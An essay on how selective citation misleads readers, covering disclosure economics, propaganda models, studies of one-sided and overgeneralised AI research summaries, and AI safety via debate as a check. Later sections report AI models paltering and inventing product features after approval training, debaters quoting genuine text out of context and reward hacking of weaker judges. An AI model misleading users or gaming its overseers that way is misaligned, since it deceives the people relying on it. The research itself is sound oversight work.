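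An argument can support its conclusion even when the person making it had a motive to select the evidence. The ratio of 1.6 is above 1, so the memo gives a little support to its recommendation, and a one-sided memo can give much more. Suppose the adviser had cited eight favourable trials out of ten, and would have done so whenever eight existed. That would happen 38% of the time if the supplement works and about 1% of the time if it doesn't. The ratio is then 31, so a reader who began at even odds should be 97% confident that the supplement works, even knowing that the adviser wanted to persuade them.

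Readers can also learn something when a keen advocate cites little evidence. If the adviser knew of all ten trials and had room to cite four favourable ones but cited only two, the reader could infer that the other eight were unfavourable and that the supplement had about a 1% chance of working.

Yudkowsky warns that people can dismiss any evidence they dislike by saying it was filtered. He thinks this is especially tempting for people who already follow a dispute. They probably know the best arguments for their own side, so hearing the other side's case gives them no reason to suppose that further unseen evidence supports them. A newcomer who has heard only one side has much more reason to be wary. An official who has read a systematic review of the ten trials should therefore discount the memo for its selection less than one who has read only the memo, because the first official already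 knows what the adviser omitted.

### Can sceptical readers force authors to disclose everything?

Economists have an optimistic argument about selective evidence. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, describes a salesman who can withhold any of his data about a product but can't misreport it. If the buyer can tell when data is missing and assumes it is very unfavourable, the salesman does best by revealing everything.

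In the supplement example, suppose readers know that the adviser has the results of all ten trials and wants them to accept the recommendation. An adviser with ten favourable results will show them all, so readers who see an incomplete record will assume that at most nine were favourable. An adviser with exactly nine then gains by showing everything, because otherwise readers will suspect eight or fewer. The same reasoning applies to an adviser with eight, and so on down, until readers take any missing result as a sign that the results are terrible.

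This requires readers to know what evidence the author holds, notice that some is missing, understand what the author wants, and assume the worst about what is missing. The author also needs an easy and credible way to show the full record. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, conclude that a sophisticated, well-informed decision-maker may not need competing advocates. If the decision-maker lacks sophistication or information, competition generally isn't enough, though it can help if the advocates' interests are sufficiently opposed.

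Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. An official who has time to read about only four trials is in much the same position. Scepticism stops the official from overrating the memo, but the official still doesn't learn the other six results.

In another stable outcome, the buyer ignores every report and the salesman says nothing useful. Milgrom rejects this outcome as unreasonable, because a buyer who received a very precise report wouldn't ignore it.

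The argument also fails when readers don't know how much evidence the author has. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) studies an author who can drop observations from a large dataset to make it look like a smaller, more favourable one. Readers can't distinguish this author from an honest one who had little data to begin with, so they are somewhat sceptical of both. This lowers the honest author's credibility and raises that of an author with plenty of bad data. In the supplement example, an adviser who found only four trials and reported them all deserves 90% confidence, but readers who think there may be 10 or 20 trials will give the recommendation 58%.

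#### How sceptical readers actually are

Laboratory experiments suggest that many readers are too trusting even in favourable conditions. In Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), participants played a simple game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' expectations about receivers were accurate on average, and how much they withheld was strongly related to those expectations. The pressure to disclose is therefore weaker than in Milgrom's argument, because it depends on readers treating silence as a bad sign, and senders can tell that many won't.

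Seeing one fact reported also doesn't easily make readers suspicious about another that is left out. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, another laboratory study, senders disclosed more unfavourable information when they could report on two attributes instead of one. They expected that revealing only one would make receivers suspicious about the other, but the receivers did not become more sceptical. A memo that reports falls but omits side effects may benefit from the same lack of suspicion.

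These experiments mostly concern silence, whereas the supplement memo presents plenty of evidence and omits the rest. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested both problems together. Senders saw a state hidden from receivers and a set of signals about it. They could show receivers at most one signal in some versions and at most three in others. The set contained either exactly as many signals as the sender could show, or 10, or 50. Everyone knew both numbers.

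As the set of available signals grew, senders showed more favourable signals and receivers rightly became more sceptical, but receivers' guesses were still too high in every version. They made mistakes of similar size about withheld and selected evidence, but selection distorted their guesses more overall because it was far more common. A minority of senders seemed reluctant to mislead and held back flattering signals when the true state was poor, so the evidence was somewhat more informative than theory predicts.

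Outside the laboratory, readers rarely know how many studies an author could have chosen from, so they may well do worse than these participants. Farina and colleagues also point out that requiring senders to disclose a fixed number of signals does little when they have many to choose from. A ministry rule that every memo must cite at least four trials would have the same weakness, because the adviser already cites four favourable ones.

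### How real studies can mislead policymakers

Selecting evidence can do more damage when someone keeps passing on favourable studies for years. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) presents a computer model of this, based on the tobacco industry's campaign against evidence that smoking causes cancer. In 1954, an industry research committee sent a pamphlet emphasising favourable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers.

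In the model, scientists compare two options, such as two medical treatments. Everyone knows that the old one succeeds half the time. The new one is slightly better, but the scientists don't know that. In each round, those who favour the new treatment test it a fixed number of times and share the results with some colleagues. All the scientists then update their beliefs. Policymakers start out doubtful about the new treatment. They run no tests but hear from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result and sends policymakers only those in which the new treatment succeeded less than half the time.

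Every study is real and unbiased, and the propagandist reports each one accurately. Even so, in many simulations the scientists correctly concluded that the new treatment was better while the policymakers became almost certain it was worse.

Misleading by selecting evidence is easiest when studies are small, because chance is more likely to push their results the wrong way. Suppose a new treatment succeeds 55% of the time. A propagandist arguing against it can cite any study in which it succeeds less than half the time, and larger studies are less likely to produce that result.

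| Patients in each study | Chance that a study wrongly favours the old treatment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 1,000 | Less than 0.1% |

Weatherall and colleagues also let the propagandist run studies and publish only the convenient ones. With enough money to test 1,000 patients, the propagandist would do best to run 1,000 studies of one patient each. The new treatment would fail in about 450 of them, and publishing only those would make it look as if the treatment never worked. A single study of all 1,000 patients would almost certainly favour the treatment, leaving the propagandist nothing to publish.

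The same applies when the propagandist only passes on other people's work. When the scientists could collect 100 data points per round between them, policymakers were harder to mislead if a few scientists ran large studies than if many ran small ones. Without a propagandist, policymakers did well either way. Small studies are a problem mainly when someone else decides which of them a policymaker sees, since anyone who sees all of them can pool their results in a meta-analysis.

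Stronger tests would help a reader of the supplement memo too. Imagined trials could each favour the supplement with probability 0.9 if it works and 0.1 if it doesn't. An adviser searching ten such trials of a useless supplement would find four favourable ones only about 1% of the time, compared with 62% for the weaker trials assumed earlier.

The propagandist also does better when the two treatments are nearly equal, when many scientists are working on the problem, and when each policymaker hears from few of them. If policymakers still hear from the same number of scientists, more research mainly gives the propagandist more studies to choose from. Policymakers are harder to mislead when they hear from more scientists, which is an argument for relying on systematic reviews.

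The model assumes that policymakers can receive the same study from both a scientist and the propagandist, and that they count it twice. These assumptions make the propagandist look more powerful. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double-counting, the propagandist had less influence, but the overall pattern remained.

The more important assumption is that policymakers take every result at face value. Weatherall and colleagues describe the policymakers as updating rationally, in that they apply the rules of probability to each result. But the policymakers never allow for the propagandist's choice of what to send, which is the same mistake made by the reader who gave the supplement 90%. The model therefore shows that filtering can mislead people who overlook it, not that it must mislead everyone. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policymakers might adjust how they update, but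 warn that some reasonable-looking ways of discounting unreliable sources can leave a community permanently polarised.

Selecting evidence can slow learning even when nobody means to mislead. In another version of the model, policymakers got all their information from a journalist who tried to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than when the journalist reported two results at random or reported everything. Balanced reporting never made their beliefs more accurate than either alternative, because the journalist kept reporting as many results for the weaker side as for the stronger one.

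## Judging a research summary written by AI

The adviser could ask a deep research system to write the supplement memo and have it within minutes. Whether this makes misleading citations more common depends on what the adviser would have written otherwise. A system may well cover the evidence better than a hurried official but worse than a team doing a systematic review. Most tests of AI summaries can't settle this because they don't compare the summaries with ones written by people. Researchers usually check a summary against the text it summarises, a fixed set of documents, or what the same model wrote before a change in its training.

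### Answers that take the question's side

In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine public AI search and deep research systems. Of these questions, 168 came from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public controversies, and were worded in favour of one side, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" A language model labelled each statement in an answer as supporting, opposing or neutral towards the position in the question. The researchers counted an answer as one-sided unless it had at least one statement for and one against.

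They also counted how often an answer was both one-sided and very confident in tone, and how many of its relevant statements no source listed by the system supported. These are the results for six of the nine systems, as of August 2025.

| System | One-sided answers | One-sided and very confident | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 12.5% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 97.5% |
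| YouChat, deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, web search | 69.7% | 16.4% | 58.9% |
| Gemini, deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 53.6% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 90.2% |

GPT-5's deep research answers averaged 142 statements, and an answer needed only one on the other side to avoid counting as one-sided. Even so, 54.7% were one-sided, compared with 69.7% in quick search. Perplexity's rate was also lower in deep research mode, at 63.1% compared with over 83% in quick search. Microsoft's quick search, however, was one-sided less often than Copilot's Think Deeper mode.

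The worst scores are harder to interpret, because an answer that took neither side also counted as one-sided. Copilot's answers averaged only about five statements relevant to the question and Gemini's about three, which leaves little room for balance. Copilot's answers were also never both one-sided and very confident, so some may have been evasive rather than slanted.

I would not lean on the exact figures either.

 

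The paper reports that GPT-5's deep research mode scored exactly 87.5% on four separate measures (counting 12.5% unsupported as 87.5% supported), which is an odd coincidence. It also gives two different figures for Gemini's citation accuracy. A language model judged whether sources supported statements, and its judgements correlated only moderately (0.62) with human annotators' judgements.

Someone who asks a leading question, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, is requesting reasons for one side, and a human assistant might give only those. Venkit and colleagues didn't put the questions to people, so their results can't show that AI systems are more one-sided than human researchers.

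One example is more troubling than the averages. When GPT-5's deep research mode was asked about the same debate twice, with wording that favoured each side in turn, it argued for the favoured side both times. Someone who read only one of these reports couldn't tell that different wording would have produced the opposite case.

### What the system reads first

The order of search results can have a similar effect. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, gave a public AI research agent 36 questions, each with a fixed set of documents for and against a claim. The supporting documents came first in half the runs, and the opposing ones in the other half. In 49% of the 216 runs, the first two documents the agent read had a different average direction (for, against or neutral) from the full set.

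An agent that just read from the top would do about this badly, since one of the two orders always puts the less representative documents first. What the agent read early also changed what it did next. Each pair of runs began with the same query, but by the fourth search, the two runs were using different queries in 64% of pairs and had read different sequences of documents in 75%. The experiment shows that the later queries depended on what came before, but not that the agent was looking for confirmation.

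Reading more studies reduced the error in a separate test on 200 questions from medical systematic reviews. Xiao and colleagues scored the direction of each study from −1 to 1, and the average of the studies read was off by about 0.36 after one study and 0.17 after four. These tests used small or older models and very short searches, so a commercial system that reads dozens of pages may do better.

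The researchers also propose a statistical correction. It predicts the direction of every available document, then adjusts the prediction using the documents the agent read and the probability that it would have chosen them. For the public agent, this reduced the average error from 0.57 to 0.23. Most of the gain came from the predictions, which had an average error of 0.24 without using anything the agent had read. The correction also requires a complete list of the available documents. An editor who had such a list for the supplement trials would do better to read the trials.

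### Which papers models choose to cite

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared models with people in *Citing Less Critically*. They took 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language technology and blanked out the sentences containing citations, about 64,000 in all. For each gap, they gave a model the paper's title, the section heading, the sentences on either side and the number of works cited there. The model then wrote a replacement sentence and named the same number of real papers.

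Another model labelled each sentence by how it used the cited work. A supporting citation draws on work that agrees with the paper, a contrasting one refers to a rival method or a conflicting finding, and the rest mention something as background. Human authors wrote contrasting sentences 19% of the time, compared with 10.7% to 17.2% for the six models. Where the human sentence was contrasting, the models' version was also contrasting in only 35% to 51% of cases, and was supporting in 13% to 31%. The models changed a supporting sentence to a contrasting one in only 4% to 8% of cases.

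The models also tended to choose older and more famous papers. For contrasting citations, they chose papers 1.6 to 3.3 years older than those the human authors chose. For supporting citations, the papers they chose had been cited up to 4.5 times as often as the human authors' choices. This could matter for a memo about a treatment, because the famous paper is often the first to report a benefit, and the trials that fail to repeat it come later.

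The comparison somewhat favours the human authors, who knew their own findings and whose results they contradicted, while a model had to guess from two sentences and a title. "Contrasting" citations also include those to older methods that a paper claims to improve on, which are common in this field and have little to do with unwelcome evidence. The shortfall therefore doesn't show that the models would leave out the six unfavourable supplement trials. But live web search barely changed GPT-5.1's tone, so poor access to papers is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

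Readers may not notice such gaps. According to *LLMs for Academic Workflows* (2026), AI-written literature reviews left out influential studies, yet human experts rated every review as good or better. The omissions are somewhat at odds with the preference for famous papers, though the limited archive used for these reviews may explain some of them. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes a review that a model wrote from papers it had selected itself. The review seemed competent at first, and only a closer reading showed how superficially it engaged with the papers.

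### Lost caveats

A system can pick the right papers and still overstate what they found. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten models and looked for three ways of broadening a result: turning a finding about particular participants into a claim about a whole category of people, switching from the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

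In one case, a trial found that a weekly dose of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model summarised this by calling the drug "an effective and safe treatment option". The summary omitted the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and added a claim about safety.

Of 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The table shows how many summaries contained one, first when the researchers only asked for a summary and then when they also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

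| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse, and nobody has a tested explanation for this. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising science because none of the three Claude models they tested differed significantly from the original abstracts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet broadened almost exactly as many conclusions as ChatGPT-4.5, whose difference from the abstracts was only just statistically significant.

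For 100 full medical articles, the researchers also compared AI summaries with ones that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for doctors. The experts' conclusions were about as cautious as those in the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

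This is the clearest evidence that AI summaries can be worse than human ones, but the human in this comparison was a specialist writing for other specialists. A university press office might have done no better than the models. Some of the changes counted as broadened conclusions are also trivial, such as saying that coffee "does not" cause extra heartbeats where the study said it "did not".

AI systems that can't get past a paywall may have only the abstract to work from. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) asked a language model to rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly articles in eight journals stated their main result. In six of the journals, articles stated it least strongly in the discussion section and more strongly in the abstract. The exceptions were the humanities and social science journals.

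Thelwall infers that a model relying on abstracts may present findings too confidently. This is plausible, but he didn't test any summaries, and he used only one model and one publisher. The conclusions sections were sometimes worded even more confidently than the abstracts, so a reviewer with access to the full text should look for caveats in the discussion rather than rely on the conclusions.

### When a convincing source is wrong

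A report can cite a source accurately and still mislead because the source is false. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether deep research systems adopt a false conclusion when they find credible-looking documents that support it. The study used 100 research tasks and six combinations of software and language model. None of the reports adopted the false conclusions without such documents, but an average of 54.7% did when one was present. Adding more documents never raised the average above 61%.

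In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the systems responded to signs of authority. When documents appeared to come from prestigious institutions, 61.0% of reports adopted the false conclusion, compared with 46.2% when the institutions were obscure. Style mattered more, with rates of 61.0% for documents written like research papers and 37.5% for those written like social media posts. Google's Gemini Deep Research was much more sensitive to the institution, with rates of 54% for prestigious ones and 8% for obscure ones. O'Brien and colleagues' experiments with fictional research showed that people are open to the same influence, but Zhu and colleagues didn't include a human comparison.

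The models could recognise the problem. Before the experiment, the researchers had kept only documents that five models, each with web search, had all judged misleading, and those five included the three that later wrote the reports. A model that rejected a document when asked about it directly could still rely on it during a long task. *DRNOISE* (2026) describes a related failure, in which research agents don't consistently check the underlying records when a plausible document gives a direct answer.

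Precautions helped only partly. Without them, 60% to 76% of reports from one of the two software packages adopted the false conclusion, depending on the model. Instructions to verify evidence lowered this to 37% to 57%, and a second agent that checked the finished report lowered it to 20% to 58%. Using both brought one model down to 15% but left another at 62%, perhaps because the checking agent searched the same collection and found the same false documents.

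### Training that rewards approval

Developers often train models to give the kinds of answers that people, or a model standing in for them, rate highly. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined two small models before and after such training. In one test, the model acted as a shopping assistant that knew about products' features while the customer could see only their prices. Training raised customer satisfaction, but it also increased paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, by 57.8%. On two broader sets of questions, paltering rose by 7.9% and 4.1%.

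Paltering also became more harmful after training. The estimated harm to customers' choices when an answer contained it rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale, after allowing for other kinds of misleading language. After training, paltering did more harm than unsupported claims.

The assistant also told more outright falsehoods after training. When it had no information about a feature the customer wanted, it claimed that the product had the feature 84.5% of the time, up from 20.9% before training. Its internal estimates of what was true seem to have changed much less than what it told customers.

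The results come from a simulated shop and from models (Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b) that are now very old. The training rewarded immediate satisfaction, whereas commercial developers usually reward several things at once. A language model decided which answers were misleading, and human raters agreed with one another only slightly better than chance, although the model matched their majority view in 70% to 90% of cases.

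When Liang and colleagues told models to serve both a user and an institution with its own interests, the models used every kind of misleading language more often. An official who tells a deep research system which policy the ministry has already chosen may create a similar conflict.

The amount of evidence can also persuade people more than its quality. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 19 models tried to change the political views of 76,977 British adults. Of the eight strategies tested, including storytelling and moral appeals, giving lots of facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be persuasive.

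The extra claims were less accurate. With this fact-heavy strategy, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other strategies it made fewer than ten, of which 78% were accurate. A fact-heavy conversation therefore contained roughly 15 accurate claims and ten inaccurate ones, while other conversations contained at most about eight accurate claims and two inaccurate ones.

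The inaccurate claims don't seem to explain why people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims predicted persuasion, and taking into account how many were false didn't improve the prediction. That fits Costello and colleagues' finding that a model limited to accurate claims could still raise belief in conspiracy theories. A report with 60 accurate footnotes might persuade people similarly. However, Hackenburg and colleagues studied conversations, which were considerably more persuasive than a written message.

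### The case for AI summaries

Human authors set a fairly low standard. They cite favourable results more often than unfavourable ones, and about one in six quotations in medical papers is wrong in some way. Among the citations that Liu and colleagues could trace through co-authorship records, human authors also cited themselves or a direct collaborator 7% to 10% of the time, while every model did so less than 1.6% of the time. A model has no earlier papers of its own to promote, and it may lead a reader to research from outside an author's circle of collaborators.

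AI also makes it cheap to look for contrary evidence. Few ministries would pay a second adviser to spend a week arguing against the first one's memo, but anyone with a deep research system can request the opposite case and have it the same day. This seems to me the best argument

 for using these systems, provided that someone actually makes the request. Ding and colleagues found that people checked under 10% of the cited answers they saw, so many users probably won't. An advocate can use the same cheap searches to produce several one-sided reports and send out the most convincing.

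The two studies that directly compared models with people had mixed results. In one, some models dropped more caveats than medical experts did. In the other, models wrote fewer contrasting citations than human authors but relied much less on personal connections. An editor would most like to see a person and an AI system given the same question and followed from the first search to the conclusion, but neither study did this.

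A search found no tests of the leading models of late 2026, though some may exist. The newest models in the studies above, such as DeepSeek-V4 Pro, are well behind those leaders. Peters and Chin-Yee found that several newer models overgeneralised more than older ones, so better models may not make fewer of these mistakes. For now, readers can reasonably treat an AI summary like a memo from a well-read adviser who may have searched only in the direction the question suggested.

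### Asking the question in both directions

Because a system may follow the wording of a question, a reviewer can change the wording and see what else changes:

1. Ask the question in both directions, in separate conversations. For the memo, the reviewer might ask for evidence that the supplement prevents falls in people over 65, then for evidence that it doesn't.
2. Compare the two source lists and mark every comparable study that appears in only one of them.
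3. Ask for the strongest study against the original conclusion, with its design, size and result, and read that study.
4. Write a conclusion from the combined list and check whether it differs from the original.

Venkit and colleagues' example supports the first step, but nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure. Separate conversations matter because a model's first answer may bias its later answers toward agreeing with it if they are in the same conversation.

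Suppose the first report accurately cites the four favourable trials and the second accurately cites the six that found no difference. The reviewer now has all ten trials, and under the assumptions used earlier, the probability that the supplement works falls from 90% to 13%. If both reports cite the same trials but reach opposite conclusions, the disagreement lies in the inference, and the reviewer should write out each report's warrant. Matching sources and conclusions are reassuring, but both searches could have missed the same unpublished trial.

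The overlap between two searches can also give a rough idea of how much they missed. Suppose two different systems receive the same neutral question and find eight and five trials, with four in common. The first system found four of the second's five trials, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all existing trials, its eight trials imply a total of ten. The estimate will be too low if both systems favour well-known trials, as they probably do. The two searches from step 1 would make the estimate too high, because their opposite wording reduces the overlap.

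The third step needs some scepticism because a system asked for a contrary study will usually offer something. The reviewer should confirm that the study exists and judge it by the same criteria as the best favourable one. If the strongest objection the system can find is a trial with 30 participants, the conclusion is slightly more credible. The reviewer can also start a fresh conversation to ask about any source that alone supports much of the argument, since the models in Zhu and colleagues' experiment recognised misleading documents more reliably that way.

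A system can draft the new conclusion if the reviewer gives it the combined list and a neutral question. The reviewer should then compare each finding with its source, looking especially for a missing dose, a wider population or a recommendation the researchers never made.

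## Using an opposing debater to expose selective citation

A reviewer who asks an AI system for the case for the supplement, then for the case against it, gets two reports with no rebuttals and has to notice where they conflict. Alternatively, the reviewer can watch two AI systems attack each other's arguments. If one side leaves out six trials, the other has a good reason to bring them up.

The idea comes from research on scalable oversight, which studies how people or weaker AI systems can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who knows less than they do. Developers could then train the systems on the judge's verdicts. A debater who misleads the judge gives the opponent something to expose, so honest arguments should usually win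 if misleading arguments are easier to expose than to make. The paper reported only a basic experiment with images, and debate in ordinary language was still a proposal.

### Genuine quotes from the wrong scene

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran debates about science-fiction stories. Two copies of a language model read the whole story, and each argued for a different answer to a question about it. The judge saw the question, the two answers and the debate, but not the story. Each debater wrote up to 150 words in each of three rounds. A program checked whether their quotations matched the story word for word, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. Human judges saw matching quotations in green and the others in yellow.

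One question was about a hike that Teena takes with her neighbour Eddie. The correct answer was that they looked for uranium, found none and had lunch, while the wrong one was that Eddie taught her all about isotopes on the hike. The debater for the wrong answer quoted Eddie explaining how scientists make elements radioactive. The program correctly marked the quote as genuine, but Eddie gives that explanation later, over dinner.

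In the second round, the opponent pointed this out and quoted Teena's mother asking Eddie to explain what a radioisotope is. The debater for the wrong answer responded with further genuine quotes about atomic energy, and eventually argued that the timing of the lesson mattered less than Teena's "ongoing learning experience". The judge chose the correct answer with 85% confidence, noting that the conversation about isotopes seemed to have happened at dinner.

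The program could confirm Eddie's words but not the scene they came from, so the judge needed the opponent to supply the context. Even then, the judge took the order of events partly on trust, because the mother's question shows that she was in the conversation but doesn't show when it took place.

An opponent can also notice a misleading quote and still lose. In another debate, the question was what a character called Paul was doing in Tangier. Paul says he is researching for a "meat trust", and the narrator replies that he himself is scouting for thrill-seeking tourists. The debater for the wrong answer quoted the narrator's reply as if Paul had said it. The opponent objected but kept repeating the line about meat, which didn't show who was speaking. Quoting the narrator's question just before that line ("What're you doing here on Earth?" I asked him) would have helped a great deal. Khan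 and colleagues present this as a typical failed debate, in which the side that was right chose its evidence badly.

Labeling genuine quotes as verified helps only if the judge takes the labels into account, and the first AI judges in the study didn't. When the researchers changed the labels on one side's quotes from verified to unverified in finished debates, the judge's accuracy barely changed. They then rewrote the instructions to explain the labels and tell the judge to be strict about them. After that, accuracy was high when the wrong side's quotes were labeled unverified and low when the right side's were. The new instructions protect a judge against invented quotes, but may make a genuine quote from the wrong scene look more trustworthy than it should.

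AI judges were also more accurate with only the quotes than with both quotes and arguments, and least accurate with only the arguments. A human reviewer might therefore try reading both sides' evidence before reading either side's arguments.

### Experiments with hidden texts

The first tests with people were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people who knew a long text write convincing arguments for a correct answer and for an incorrect one. These arguments did not help judges who hadn't read the full text. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without any arguments.

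*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) had more success. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team, and judges could ask questions and decide when to stop. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time and the judge hears no opposing side. Khan and colleagues made the same comparison and also had judges answer without any help.

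| Experiment | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters and judges | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters, human judges | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo debaters, human judges | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo debaters, AI judges | 76% | 54% | 48% |

A judge who believed every consultant would be right 50% of the time, so the AI judges gained very little from consultancy. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, judges saw an average of only 3.5% of the story, yet their accuracy was within nine percentage points of the researchers' estimated ceiling of 92.5%.

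The judges' mistakes show why an opponent helps expose selective citation. In 52% of the wrong verdicts in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In Khan and colleagues' study, the figure was 74%. Their consultants quoted passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and avoided the ones that would disprove it. When a judge's questions turned up nothing, the judge couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding a passage or no such passage existed. Someone who has only the supplement memo is in much the same position.

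Debate relies on the opponent to find the hidden passage, and it fails when the opponent does this badly. Among debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the debater for the correct answer used evidence poorly in 46% in the earlier study and 67% in the later one. Michael and colleagues' percentages come from only about 25 wrong verdicts in each format, and the ten-point advantage they found for debate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04).

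Their GPT-4 debaters gave no advantage over consultancy, partly because GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, compared with 74% when it argued for the right answer. It also repeated itself, and 35% of the quoted material in its debates had already appeared. Khan and colleagues used a newer model and selected the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each turn. As their debaters became more persuasive, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. Both models are now very old, but if the pattern holds, a single persuasive adviser becomes more of a problem as AI improves.

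### How much the exchange adds

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also compared debate with a judge who answers alone, because consultancy is easy to beat. With AI judges, debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, which included mathematics, coding and logic. When the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't, debate also beat the judge working alone, but not a judge who had read the article. On tasks where everyone had the same information, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage.

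This suggests that debate helps mainly by bringing out evidence the judge hasn't seen. That is encouraging for using debate against selective citation, where the problem is that evidence has been left out. It also suggests that a judge who can read the evidence should do so.

Debate lets a judge hear both sides and hear them answer each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) helps separate these benefits by including figures for "double consultancy", in which the judge gets a separate case for each answer and neither side responds to the other.

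| Questions | One consultant | Two separate consultants | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Hard | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

On easy questions, nearly all of the nine-point gain came from hearing both cases. On hard questions, about 60% of the gain came from hearing both cases, and the rest came from the exchange between debaters. Asking a research system for the case on each side of a question may therefore provide much of the benefit of a debate with fewer resources.

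### Newer results

Judges in the reading experiments had no prior opinion about the stories, but a health official may well have one about the supplement. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an experiment in which people with different beliefs about COVID-19 judged whether claims about it were true. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after an AI debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after an AI consultancy. Even after a debate, they still got three in ten judgements wrong. The debate group started slightly ahead, so the fairest measure of its advantage is the difference between the two changes, about eight points.

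*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate without hidden text. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, and another copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model that could see the problem and the solution then judged whether the solution was correct. The score measured how well judges recognised both correct and incorrect solutions. Adding a critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of models, compared with hearing only the proposer, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two pairings.

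In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the unsuccessful ones, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked much less once a critic had spoken, tending instead to summarise its objection as if it were testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but the explanation is plausible for people too, since an editor who accepts an opponent's objections without checking them is still relying on an advocate.

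Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and removing later rounds made no measurable difference. A ministry could reasonably start with one good critique of the memo and pay for a full debate only if the critique raises a serious dispute.

These experiments used debate to help a judge, but the inventors of debate also wanted to use it to train models. A model trained on an AI judge's approval may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, a problem called reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the answers got worse. When the model also learned to criticise its own solutions in debates, the judge stayed reliable for longer. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with it,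 and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, its criticisms grew longer and longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers think debaters will probably learn to manipulate the judge unless developers restrict them. They also report that another team's similar experiment produced critics that won with spurious objections.

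Human judges have similar weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that tactics such as jargon and padding shifted people's verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

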